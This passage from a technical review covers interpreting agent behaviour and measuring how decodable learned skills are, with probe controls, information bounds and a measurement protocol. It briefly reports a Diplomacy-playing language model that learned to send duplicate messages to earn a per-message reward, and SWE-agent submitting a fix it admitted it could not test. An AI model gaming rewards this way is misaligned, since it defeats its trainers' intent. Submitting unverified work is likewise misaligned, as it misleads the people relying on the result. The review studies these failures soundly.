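The researchers generated hypotheses in two ways. In the first, a separate language model, Gemma 3, processed the transcripts, and a sparse autoencoder broke its activations down into features. The features therefore describe the text the player produced rather than the player's own network, so this method decodes behaviour. A program picked out features whose activity rose or fell during training. Another language model explained each one and grouped those that seemed to capture related behaviour. One group included features for empires and royal titles, and led to the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon.

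In the other method, one language model summarised each game and then each batch of games, and another proposed hypotheses from the batch summaries. The hypotheses were mostly about strategy over a whole game, such as increasing hostility towards Germany. In both methods, a language model interpreted the behaviour in place of an analyst.

Three developers of the Diplomacy training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They marked whether each hypothesis was clear enough to apply to new examples and whether it was helpful enough to explore further. In a separate test, language models read two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to put them in order, first without a hypothesis and then with one.

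| Source of the hypotheses | Clear | Helpful | Significantly improved the judges' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 86% | 90% | 3 of 14 |
| Single features | 72% | 63% | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped features | 83% | 85% | 26 of 29 |

The hypotheses that the experts liked best were the least useful to the judges. The 250-token excerpts were long enough to show a royal title but usually too short to show a change in strategy, which may be part of the reason.

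The way the researchers chose excerpts also made the judges' task easier. If a hypothesis said that a behaviour increased, they took the late excerpt from a passage that showed the behaviour and chose the early excerpt at random. A judge who had read the hypothesis needed only to find the excerpt that showed the behaviour. Success shows that the behaviour was recognisable, but is weaker evidence that it became more common. However, the researchers reported similar average gains, of about 7 or 8 percentage points, when they chose both excerpts at random.

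Thirty-two people then did the same kind of task, using 12 hypotheses from grouped features and 6 from summaries. Without a hypothesis, they chose correctly 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Seven of the feature hypotheses and one of the summary hypotheses raised their accuracy, and the other ten lowered it. The hypothesis that the player increasingly divided the map into "spheres" of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language. These figures are rough because there were only 277 answers, or about eight per hypothesis in each condition.

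A plausible description of an agent's behaviour can therefore make a person worse at recognising that behaviour. Asking experts whether the descriptions seemed helpful would not have revealed this. The researchers also tested some of the hypotheses by giving them as advice to an untrained player, whose average score rose by 14.2%.

Some of the features pointed to problems in training. The player earned a small reward for each message it sent, and it learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, although these earned no reward. A simple search for repeated text confirmed both trends, so the finding doesn't depend on the accuracy of the feature's label.

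Features also distinguished the successful run from the failed one at training step 6 of 25, three steps before the runs' rewards diverged. The difference came mainly from one feature, which was active when the player correctly used the command to end a phase of the game. This is a useful diagnosis of why one run failed, but with only one run of each kind, it isn't clear whether the feature would give early warning of another failure.

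### A fixed list of actions

Clusters and features from one study are hard to compare with those from another, because each set of names fits only its own recordings. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common vocabulary for describing what language-model agents do, called Act-ONOMY. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning, reasoning, executing and reflecting, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories. The researchers developed it from 565 descriptions of agents in 20 research papers. A language model suggested a category for each description, and six of the researchers reviewed the suggestions.

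The meaning of each label is fixed before anyone looks at a recording. A language model then reads the recording turn by turn, marks the passages that indicate a behaviour, and labels each one at all three levels. It keeps the exact quotation so that a person can check the label.

Gao and colleagues applied this to 100 recordings from each of three systems. AG2 and HyperAgent are multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents work together, and SWE-agent is a single agent. The AG2 recordings were of work on mathematics problems, and the others were of attempts to fix software faults.

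| System | Reasoning | Executing | Reflecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent | 24.0% | 17.3% | 4.7% |
| SWE-agent | 15.7% | 29.5% | 3.7% |

In AG2, 20.3% of the labelled passages were executing and only 0.8% were reflecting. AG2 had the highest share of evaluating among the systems compared, at 13.6%. Gao and colleagues think this may be due to the mathematics problems and to instructions to verify answers. Profiles from different samples of one system's recordings were much more alike than profiles from different systems.

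Stable profiles don't show that the systems cause the differences. HyperAgent and SWE-agent were doing the same kind of task, but AG2 was doing a different one. All 100 of the HyperAgent recordings were also of failed attempts, and agents may behave differently when they are stuck. The profiles also combine everything that a system's agents wrote. They can show that a quarter of HyperAgent's labelled passages were reasoning, but not which of its agents did the reasoning or whether the agents worked well together.

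A shared vocabulary is useful only if different people apply it in the same way. Gao and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. On 20 sentences from research papers, two of the researchers reached 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions. Real recordings were harder:

| Level | Two people (90 quotations) | A person and a model (36 quotations) | Three models (523 passages) |
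|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.76 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.71 |
| 120 categories | 0.27 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.65 |

The middle column gives the range for three different models, and the last column uses a version of kappa for three raters.

People agreed well on the broad actions, so it is reasonable to compare systems at that level. For the narrowest categories, two people chose the same label only 30% of the time, and a model and a person agreed about as rarely. The models agreed with each other far more often, although the samples were different and the models' figures cover only passages that all three had marked. The models may share a way of resolving doubtful cases, so their agreement doesn't make their labels correct.

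The narrow categories are also likely to yield the most useful findings. In one failed attempt, SWE-agent wrote that it ought to test its change, noted that it couldn't run the necessary server, and submitted the change anyway. The broad labels would record this as evaluating followed by executing. Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 32 more recordings and found it in 4 of 16 failures and 1 of 16 successes. That difference is too small to rule out chance, and a larger count would depend on labels that people often disagree about.

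## How is decodability measured, and what can inflate the score?

The training system stores the code behind every trajectory, so each of a skill decoder's guesses is either right or wrong. The decoder's accuracy is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how often the agents use each skill, what else in the recording reveals the skill, and how the researchers split their data.

### What accuracy hides

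Accuracy is the share of trajectories for which the decoder gives the true code the highest probability. Suppose a team uses skill A 60% of the time, B 20%, and C and D 10% each. Guessing at random among the four codes is right 25% of the time, but a decoder that always answers A is right 60% of the time without using the trajectory, so the baseline is 60%. The single-agent methods mostly avoid this problem by drawing every code equally often. In HSD, a high-level policy chooses the codes and may strongly favour some of them.

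A confusion matrix counts how often the decoder gives each answer for each true skill. Here are invented results for 1,000 of this team's trajectories:

| True skill | Guess A | Guess B | Guess C | Guess D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 570 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The accuracy is 83%, well above 60%, yet the decoder can't tell C from D at all, so anyone using it to follow a match should treat C and D as one skill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the four skills, is 69%. It gives rare skills as much weight as common ones, so always answering A would score only 25%.

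The same imbalance occurs in research on probes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes predicted from which direction, if any, the agent would next step onto each square. Many squares belonged to the class "never", so Bush and colleagues used macro F1, which scores each class separately and averages the results. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, looked for a kind of internal state that made up only 17% of the examples from one language model. They used the same ranking score as Jaderberg and colleagues, on which random guessing gets 50% however rare the class is.

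### Counting bits

The team's uneven use of its skills also limits how much there is to decode:

*H(Z)* = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.57 bits

Even a decoder that is always right can recover at most 1.57 bits about this team's skills, compared with the 2 bits that four equally common skills would give.

Log loss takes the decoder's confidence into account. It is the average of −log₂ *q(z | τ)*, where *q(z | τ)* is the probability the decoder gives to the true code. By the bound that the training loop relies on, the trajectories carry at least *H(Z)* minus the log loss in bits of information about the code, apart from sampling error. This difference is the number of certified bits. A decoder that ignores the trajectory and always gives the four codes probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% has a log loss of 1.57 bits, which equals *H(Z)*, so it certifies zero bits.

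Subtracting the log loss from 2 bits because there are four codes is an easy mistake. It would make the decoder that ignores the trajectory appear to have found 0.43 bits. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) converts bits into an effective number of skills by raising 2 to the number of bits. It starts from the logarithm of the number of codes, which is correct for its agents because every code is equally likely. For the uneven team, the same formula would give 1.35 skills when the decoder has distinguished nothing and the answer should be 1.

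Some recent work on probes reports results in bits as well as accuracy. For example, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each probe's accuracy, its log loss on new examples, and a lower bound on the information.

A low score may mean that the skills really overlap or that the decoder had too few examples of the states it is reading. Strouse and colleagues distinguish the two by training several decoders from different starting weights and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose two decoders read the same state and there are two possible skills. If both decoders give each skill a probability of 50%, the skills probably overlap. If one decoder gives 90% to the first skill and the other gives 90% to the second, the decoders need more data. Disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, which is 0 bits in the first case and 0.53 bits in the second.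 Strouse and colleagues used it as a reward for exploring, but an evaluator could also use it to decide whether to record more matches.

### When the situation gives the skill away

A high score can be entirely misleading when a high-level policy picks skills to suit the situation. Let *S*₀ be the situation at the moment of choice, where the trajectory *τ* begins. As with ROMA's roles, the information splits into what the situation reveals about the choice of skill and what the player's later behaviour adds:

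*I(Z; τ)* = [*H(Z)* − *H(Z | S*₀*)*] + [*H(Z | S*₀*)* − *H(Z | τ)*]

= *I(Z; S*₀*)* + *I(Z; τ | S*₀*)*

Suppose a footballer's high-level policy selects the code "defend" when the opponents have the ball and "attack" otherwise, and each happens half the time. Suppose also that the code has no effect on the low-level policy. A decoder whose input includes possession still scores 100%. If researchers instead assign the codes by tossing a coin, possession no longer predicts the code and the decoder's score falls to 50%.

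*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the skill decoder's accuracy among the things to inspect when all of an agent's skills behave alike. This footballer would pass that check. The failure is realistic, since *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* warns that training both levels only on the team reward often makes skills converge on similar behaviour.

As a safeguard, the earliest method, by Gregor and colleagues, defined its objective as the mutual information between the skill and the final state, given the starting state. Later methods usually dropped the condition on the starting state. Strouse and colleagues point out that this makes no difference if the program draws skills independently of the starting state, because then *H(Z | S*₀*)* equals *H(Z)*. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) lets the choice of skill depend on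 the current state and keeps the condition. HSD also lets the choice depend on the situation, but its decoder's reward has no such condition.

Conditioning on the situation doesn't fully solve the measurement problem. If the high-level policy always picks the same code in the same situation, *S*₀ determines the code and *H(Z | S*₀*)* is zero. The behaviour then has nothing left to add, even if the skills are very different. A second footballer, whose low-level policy follows the code faithfully, would get the same results in ordinary play as the first:

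| Low-level policy | Bits from the situation | Bits added by behaviour | Accuracy in ordinary play | Accuracy with random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the code | 1 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Follows the code | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Only assigning the codes at random separates the two players.

Under random assignment, players may behave strangely when given a code they rarely held in similar situations during training. Researchers can limit this by starting from situations that occur in ordinary play and randomising one player's code for a single interval. If the simulator can restore a saved moment, they can restart play from it under each code.

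The score from ordinary play is still useful to someone who only wants to know which code is active. A spectator who infers "defend" from possession is right even if the code had no effect on play.

### How far could this affect HSD?

HSD's players chose codes according to the situation. Yang and colleagues found that code 2, the defensive one, was strongly associated with not having the ball. Their decoder's input included possession only as the change from one observation to the next. If one side holds the ball for all ten steps, that change is zero whichever side it is, so the input doesn't directly show which side has the ball.

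When the ball changes hands between two of those observations, the difference is no longer zero, and its sign shows which side had the ball before. The decoder could learn to predict code 2 whenever the player's team wins the ball, regardless of how the player moved. Sometimes the skill will have caused the steal, and then the change of possession is fair evidence of the skill, but the recording alone doesn't show when this is the case.

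Possession can also leak through movement. The low-level policy observes who has the ball, so it could learn to retreat when the opponents have it, whatever its code. The decoder could then infer possession from the retreat, and code 2 from possession. Taking differences doesn't prevent this, because a retreat is a change of position.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented figures, suppose each side has the ball half the time. When the opponents have it, players hold code 2 in 70% of intervals and each other code in 10%. When their own team has it, they hold code 2 in 10% and each other code in 30%. Possession alone then gives about 0.30 bits of information about the code. A decoder that knew only possession would be right 50% of the time, compared with 40% for one that always answered code 2. Positions on the field could add more information, since the high-level policy observes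 those too.

Once the exploration rate had fallen to its minimum in HSD's training, the program still made 5% of its code choices at random, or about seven in a full-length match. Because those choices didn't depend on the situation, training and testing a decoder only on the intervals that followed them would have shown how much the code itself changed the players' behaviour.

Yang and colleagues also ran matches with one player held at code 1 or code 2 throughout. The team won 45% of matches with a permanent attacker and 43% with a permanent defender, compared with 46% when all the players chose their own codes. Fixing a player's code also breaks the link between that code and possession, but the researchers reported only wins and losses. The nearly unchanged win rate could mean that teammates adapted to the fixed player, or that the code made little difference.

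The same confound can weaken training. If the decoder can identify the code from the situation alone, the low-level policy receives much of the decoder's reward without behaving differently under different codes.

### Other clues that give the skill away

Splitting trajectories at random between the training and test sets can inflate the score. Suppose a player holds code 2 for five intervals in a row. The five trajectories will look alike, since they come from the same phase of the same match. If some are in the training set and others in the test set, the decoder can score well by recognising the match. The problem is worse for methods that keep one code for a whole episode, because recognising the episode is then enough to name the skill. Mehrafarin and Konstas had a similar problem with states from the same chain of reasoning, which are strongly correlated. They divided their data by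 question, so that no probe was tested on a chain it had trained on. For agents, the equivalent is to keep all players' trajectories from an episode in the same set.

A decoder may also predict the code from the player's identity or the time. If one player nearly always defends, the decoder can identify that player by its starting position or a habit of movement, and then predict its usual code. If the team usually opens with code 0, the decoder can predict that code from signs of a recent kick-off. Splitting the data by episode doesn't remove these clues, because they recur in every match. Researchers can measure how much the clues help by training a decoder on only the player's number, the time and the starting situation.

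If a decoder is trained together with the policy, its score on the trajectories it trained on is unreliable. A high score on new trajectories does reflect real information, since the bound holds for any decoder, but that information may be a tiny signal that the two networks learned to use during training. Training a second decoder from scratch after the policy is fixed shows whether another decoder can find the signal. The second decoder may also score higher than the first, which learned partly from earlier versions of the policy.

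Finally, because the code numbers are arbitrary, a decoder trained on one run can fail on another even if both teams learned the same skills. Researchers sometimes need to match the codes across runs, but choosing the match that gives the highest score on the test data inflates that score. With two codes and ten test trajectories, a decoder that guesses at random would score about 62% on average after this matching. The codes should therefore be matched using trajectories that are not in the final test.

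### Controls borrowed from research on probes

Researchers who study language models have argued for years about what a probe's accuracy shows, because a powerful probe can learn a task that the network doesn't represent. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict those tags. A probe can do this only by memorising which word has which tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

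| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and became far better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its score on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage overfitting, did not reliably help.

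What a test with random labels can detect depends on how researchers assign the labels. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples in a task with three classes, and average accuracy fell to 33.2%, about the same as guessing. This is expected on new examples, since no rule connects the inputs to the labels. The check rules out some basic errors, such as testing on the training data, but it wouldn't detect a decoder that recognises individual matches, because trajectories from the same match would receive unrelated labels.

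Hewitt and Liang's test works because each word keeps the same random tag wherever it appears. The equivalent for agents is to give each match one random label, shared by all its trajectories. If a decoder can predict that label for new trajectories from the same matches, it is recognising the matches.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a version of the label-shuffling control suited to skills that change during a match. It moves whole sequences of labels from one trajectory to another, which preserves any pattern over time. On a task involving nested brackets, the control probes scored about 24%, the same as a probe would get from knowing only the position in the sequence, while the real probes scored 100%. If HSD's players tended to use code 0 early, this control would show how much of the decoder's accuracy came from timing alone. The paper repeats the shuffle ten times on networks from three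 training runs. Repetition matters because control scores vary by chance. For the same reason, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its results with the spread of the control scores as well as their average.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same random tag, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes read activations from a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the data as well as the probe. In a noisy game, a decoder might fail to memorise matches because they are hard to recognise.

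A more serious limitation is that, when skills are chosen by situation, high selectivity doesn't show that the code affects behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property in question, but the footballer that ignores its code would also produce it, with 100% on the real labels and 50% on shuffled ones. This happens because shuffling breaks the link between possession and the code along with every other link. To find out whether the code affects behaviour, researchers have to randomise it before the player acts, not after the recording.

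*Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a language model has already seen a set of exam questions, adds a second control for known confounds. Besides random labels, it requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the sets of questions. In a related comparison, Bush and colleagues found that probes trained on the agent's raw observation of the puzzle did much worse than probes trained on its activations. A skill decoder should be compared with the best decoder that uses only the starting situation, the player's number and the time.

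It isn't enough to subtract one decoder's score from the other's when they read different things. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a representation might contain exactly what the baseline lacks and still score lower than the baseline. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the representation together, then subtract. Applied to skills, this estimates *I(Z; τ | S*₀*)*:

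(log loss with *S*₀ alone) − (log loss with *S*₀ and *τ*)

This is an estimate, not a lower bound. If the first decoder is badly trained, its log loss is too high, and information that was in the starting situation is wrongly attributed to the trajectory. Both decoders therefore need to be trained with equal care.

### How easy is the skill to decode?

A probe can reach the same accuracy on two sets of skills even though one set is much easier to learn to recognise. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn by the number of bits needed to send them to someone who already has the inputs. In their online method, the sender transmits the first batch of labels without using a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next batch in fewer bits, repeating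 the process until all the labels are sent.

If four codes are equally common, sending the codes for 1,000 trajectories takes 2,000 bits without a decoder. If 100 examples are enough to train a decoder to a log loss of 0.5 bits per code, the first 100 codes take 200 bits and the other 900 take 450, for a total of 650. If the decoder needs 500 examples to get equally good, the total is 1,250 bits. The final accuracy might be the same in both cases, but the second set of skills is harder for a decoder to learn.

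When Voita and Titov probed ELMo's lowest layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%). By description length, however, the real tags were easier to decode, requiring 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random tags. Description length would be a good test for a signal that a policy and its decoder had developed together. If a new decoder needs a huge number of examples to find the signal, a person is unlikely to notice it.

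Mutual information takes no account of this kind of difficulty. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages, which carry as much mutual information about an enemy's plans as the original text but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. They define usable information relative to a family of predictors, *V*:

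*I*_V*(τ → Z)* = *H*_V*(Z)* − *H*_V*(Z | τ)*

*H*_V*(Z | τ)* is the lowest average log loss that any decoder in the family *V* can reach when given the trajectory, and *H*_V*(Z)* is the lowest without it. If *V* contains every possible decoder, the difference *H*_V*(Z)* − *H*_V*(Z | τ)* is ordinary mutual information.

The footballers who ran round the centre circle in opposite directions show why the decoder family matters. Their trajectories contain a full bit of usable information about the direction for decoders that read the positions in sequence, but none for decoders that ignore the order. A decodability score should therefore always come with a description of the decoder. Xu and colleagues also show that, for decoder families of limited complexity, the estimation error typically halves with four times as many examples. That result assumes the examples are independent, so 50 trajectories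 from one match count for much less than 50 from different matches.

### A protocol for measuring decodability

The following procedure would deal with most of these problems in a system like HSD:

1. **Fix the policy and train a fresh decoder.** Choose the type of decoder and its inputs in advance. Use one set of matches to train it, a second to adjust its settings and a third for the final score.
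2. **Hold out whole matches and some partners.** Keep every trajectory from a match in the same set. In a cooperative game, the states that a skill produces depend on the partner too, so test the decoder with teammates who did not appear in its training data. HSD's scripted teammates would have served for this. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to language models by leaving whole types of scenario out of a probe's training.
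3. **Record ordinary play and randomly assigned skills.** For the second set, begin from situations that arise in ordinary play, draw one player's code with equal chances and hold it for the usual interval. Train and test a separate decoder on these recordings. If accuracy is high in ordinary play and near chance here, the situation was giving the skill away.
4. **Train a rival decoder on the giveaways.** Give it the starting situation, the time and the player's number, and take as much care over it as over the main decoder. Also work out the score for always choosing the commonest code.
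5. **Shuffle the labels between matches.** Move whole sequences of codes, retrain the decoder and repeat at least ten times. The real score should lie well outside the range of the shuffled ones.
6. **Repeat everything on several independently trained teams.** Train a separate decoder for each team and report each result, since the variation between teams is usually what matters for a claim about the method. Yang and colleagues already had five HSD teams from their comparison of win rates.
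7. **Report more than accuracy.** Give the frequency of each skill, the confusion matrix, the balanced accuracy and the certified bits, separately for ordinary play and for random assignment.

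## Does a skill that a classifier can name mean anything to a person?

A decoder could pass every test in this protocol and still separate skills that people can't tell apart or wouldn't bother to name. The reward for being decodable depends only on whether the decoder can identify the code, so once it can, the agent gains nothing by making the difference between its skills larger, more useful or easier to describe. Most of the evidence for this problem comes from 2018 to 2022 studies of single simulated robots. Researchers have looked for it much less often in teams of agents.

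### Four neighbouring squares

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with an agent on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent has four equally common codes, and with each one it steps to a different neighbouring square. Anyone who sees where it ends up can name the code, so its position carries 2 bits of information about the code, the most possible with four codes. But the agent has visited only four of the hundred squares.

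A more adventurous agent might use each code to roam over its own quarter of the grid, spending equal time on each of 25 squares. Its score would be exactly the same. Writing *S* for the square on which the decoder finds the agent:

| What the agent does | *H(S)* | *H(S \| Z)* | *I(Z; S)* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps onto one of four neighbouring squares | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Roams over one quarter of the grid | 6.64 bits | 4.64 bits | 2 bits |

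The objective neither favours nor penalises trivial skills, but a single step is easier to learn than a tour of 25 squares. DIAYN's extra reward for acting randomly should favour the larger territories. Having more codes helps only up to a point. Laskin and colleagues note that with 100 codes, the agent could assign one to every square. It would then cover the whole grid, but a spectator who was told the code would learn only where the agent was standing.

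Rho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Guided Skill Discovery*, trace the problem to the definition of mutual information. Mutual information is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it reaches its maximum as soon as the states visited under different codes stop overlapping. A footballer who stands in one spot under code 0 and in another under code 1 gets the same score whether the spots are one metre apart or fifty. Neural networks can detect small numerical differences, so in practice the skills often differ only slightly.

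### Differences too small to see

Achiam and colleagues warned in 2018 that powerful decoders can overfit to "undetectably-small differences in trajectories", but they based this on intuition from early experiments and had not measured the effect.

A 2020 paper, *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer*, describes how such a difference could arise. A four-legged robot might lift one foot to 9 cm under one code and to 10 cm under another. The extra centimetre hardly affects how the robot walks, but a decoder with precise readings could use it to identify the code every time. The paper includes pictures of a policy that seemed to make the same clockwise turn under every code, although its training had rewarded it for being decodable. The researchers judged this by eye and don't report how accurately the decoder identified those skills, so the codes may have had no effect at all.

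That agent also trained on a task reward, so adding one, as HSD does with its team reward, doesn't guarantee that skills will look different. An agent can do the task the same way under every code and use some harmless detail to reveal which code it has.

To fix this, the paper adds random noise to the decoder's input. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 cm. From a single reading, the best possible decoder could tell 9 cm from 10 cm only 60% of the time, but 5 cm from 15 cm 99% of the time. The robot would have to make its movements more distinct to earn the same reward.

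Adding noise is less effective at hiding a small difference that lasts, because a decoder can average several readings. The decoder in the paper reads ten states at a time. If the foot stayed at the same height in all ten and the noise in each reading was independent, averaging would raise the score for the one-centimetre difference from 60% to 79%. The designer also has to choose how much noise to add to each measurement, since a centimetre may be trivial for a foot but important for a fingertip.

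### Visible differences that serve no purpose

Noise does not discourage large differences, and many of the trivial skills researchers have found are easy to see. Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, trained DIAYN with 50 codes on three simulated robots. Many of the half-cheetah's skills were static poses with slight shaking, yet the decoder could tell them apart more than 90% of the time. The ant's best skills carried it only about 0.3 units forwards or backwards over 1,000 steps, while an ant trained to run would cover hundreds. Some of the ant's decoders also exceeded 90% accuracy.

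When Laskin and colleagues tested DIAYN on a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot, every skill also got stuck in a frozen pose. They cite earlier researchers who had seen the same thing and called the results "yoga" poses.

A frozen pose can mean something to a person. Someone could describe a robot as lying on its back and recognise that pose the next time, but no one could do the same with a one-centimetre difference in foot height. Klemsdal and colleagues measured how far the robots travelled, and Laskin and colleagues mainly measured how well the skills prepared an agent for later tasks. Neither group asked viewers to name the skills, so their results are good evidence that a decodable skill can be useless but weaker evidence that it can be unrecognisable.

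One remedy is to restrict the decoder's input, as VALOR does by withholding actions and absolute positions. Klemsdal and colleagues tried to learn the restriction from examples. They recorded an expert agent that ran well and an agent that acted at random, then trained a classifier to tell their states apart after compressing each state into three or five numbers. They kept only the compression step and gave DIAYN's decoder only the compressed states, hoping these would preserve whatever distinguished expert behaviour.

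The table gives the distances covered by the skills that went furthest backwards and furthest forwards, averaged over five training runs:

| Robot | Decoder reads the full state | Decoder reads three numbers | Decoder reads five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −9.7 to 76.6 | −88.6 to 99.0 | −129.0 to 121.2 |
| Hopper | −1.0 to 3.7 | −4.3 to 10.1 | −3.1 to 7.0 |
| Ant | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

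The half-cheetah's most extreme skills improved greatly, but most of its skills still didn't move it far. Even with five numbers, half of the skills ended between 6.1 units behind the start and 6.6 units ahead. The ant didn't improve. Its compressed states mixed the speed of the body with the speeds of eight joints. Moving one joint is much easier than coordinating all of them to walk, and the decoder might not have distinguished well between walking and twitching. A restriction works only if it removes the easy ways of being distinctive, and using expert examples doesn't ensure that.

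Another remedy is to reward the agent for reaching varied states as well as for being decodable. The final version of CIC, Laskin and colleagues' method, rewards variety alone and uses the link between skills and behaviour only to learn which movements are similar. It prepared agents for later tasks better than a version that also rewarded decodability, with an average score of 0.78 against 0.62. CIC's robots flipped, jumped and walked where DIAYN's froze. But more movement doesn't necessarily make a skill easier to understand. Laskin and colleagues describe most of CIC's skills as chaotic, and picked out the orderly ones by fixing particular values of the skill variable.

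Some earlier successes may have owed more to hidden guidance from the environment than to the information objective. Laskin and colleagues compared DIAYN with a constant reward of one point per step on a hopper robot whose episodes end when it falls. With the constant reward, the robot learned to stand and balance, and it scored higher on the hopper's own task than it did with DIAYN. When episodes had a fixed length instead, both methods scored close to zero. The robot had been learning to stay upright from the rule that ended the episode, and staying upright is a large part of what people would recognise as sensible behaviour.

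### Behaviour that people have words for

The problem is worse for bodies with many joints. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated toddler with 35 controls and a state of 335 numbers. Its skills were "extremely unnatural" and included no normal crawling or walking. They argue that this is a basic limitation of rewarding information alone. Movements that people consider natural are a tiny share of everything such a body can do, and the objective does not favour them.

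Their simulated hand did better, quickly mastering 64 codes. Some of its skills were familiar gestures, such as pointing, bringing the thumb and forefinger together, and a common rude gesture. Others would have been painful for a real hand. The familiar gestures have meaning because people already use them, and the decoder's reward was no higher for pointing than for a painful splay of the fingers.

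Rho and colleagues try to build human categories into training by using a language model. A simple program turns the robot's state *s* into a sentence, and the language model describes that state with a focus that the user has chosen in a prompt. A second model converts the description into a list of numbers, *e(s)*. The distance between two states is then

*d(s, s′)* = 1 − cos(*e(s)*, *e(s′)*)

where "cos" is close to 1 for descriptions with similar meanings. The method also learns a map *φ* of the robot's states. No step on the map may be longer than the change in the description:

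‖*φ(s′)* − *φ(s)*‖ ≤ *d(s, s′)*

As in METRA, the agent earns a reward for moving across the map in the direction its skill variable specifies. If it moves without changing the description, it stays at the same point on the map and earns nothing. The agent therefore earns no reward for moving a centimetre, too little for a person to notice, or for wriggling arbitrarily, provided the description leaves out such movements.

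In one experiment, a robot arm had to push an object. The prompt told the language model to describe the distance between the arm and the object until the arm moved it, and then how far the object had moved. Waving the arm therefore earned no reward unless it brought the arm closer to the object. Another prompt restricted the skills to edible objects, and the arm learned to move a banana and a can of meat but not the other two items on the table. With the robot arm, the method found more diverse skills than five earlier methods did. A person still decides which differences count, but now does so by writing a prompt in ordinary language.

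*Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, by Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), takes the categories from people instead. A person watches a short stretch of behaviour and either marks it as irrelevant or assigns it to a category such as running or jumping. A network learns to predict these labels. Part of each skill variable specifies a category *c*, and the agent receives an extra reward of

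*r* = log *p(c | s, a)*

where *p* is the network's probability for that category, given the state and action. This has the same form as the reward for being decodable, except that the target is a category with a human meaning. Tilting the head by one degree doesn't make a robot look more like it is running, so it should earn nothing extra.

Most earlier work with human feedback asked people which of two behaviours they preferred. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that labels use people's time better when there are many categories. As the number of categories grows, a comparison becomes less likely to reveal anything about a relevant one, while a label stays about as informative. They report a wider range of relevant behaviour in simulated robots, including a half-cheetah that could both run and do backflips. However, a program supplied the labels in these experiments, which is a reasonable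 way to test the training method but can't show whether people would agree on the categories or recognise the resulting skills.

The only example here with several agents comes from basketball. In *Generating Multi-Agent Trajectories Using Programmatic Weak Supervision*, Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to imitate the recorded movements of five attacking players. One network had a single latent variable for the whole sequence of play, and its training objective included a lower bound on the mutual information between that variable and the players' movements. The network "essentially ignored" the variable, and changing it after training produced little variety.

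This failure may not carry over to methods such as HSD. Zhan and colleagues report that the network that inferred the variable from the movements and the network that acted as the decoder had learned to match each other, which can happen without the variable having much effect on the players. In HSD, the program picks the code itself and checks the decoder's output against it, so a match between two networks would not be enough to make the decoder correct.

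Zhan and colleagues had more success with labels from a simple rule. They divided half the court into 90 boxes, each five feet square, and labelled every player with the next box in which that player would come to a stop. A person can understand this label without watching any play, and the researchers could steer a simulated player by setting the label by hand. However, the label captures only what the person who wrote the rule thought to include. It shows where a player is heading, but not whether the player is going there to receive a pass or to draw a defender away.

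### Skills learned through competition

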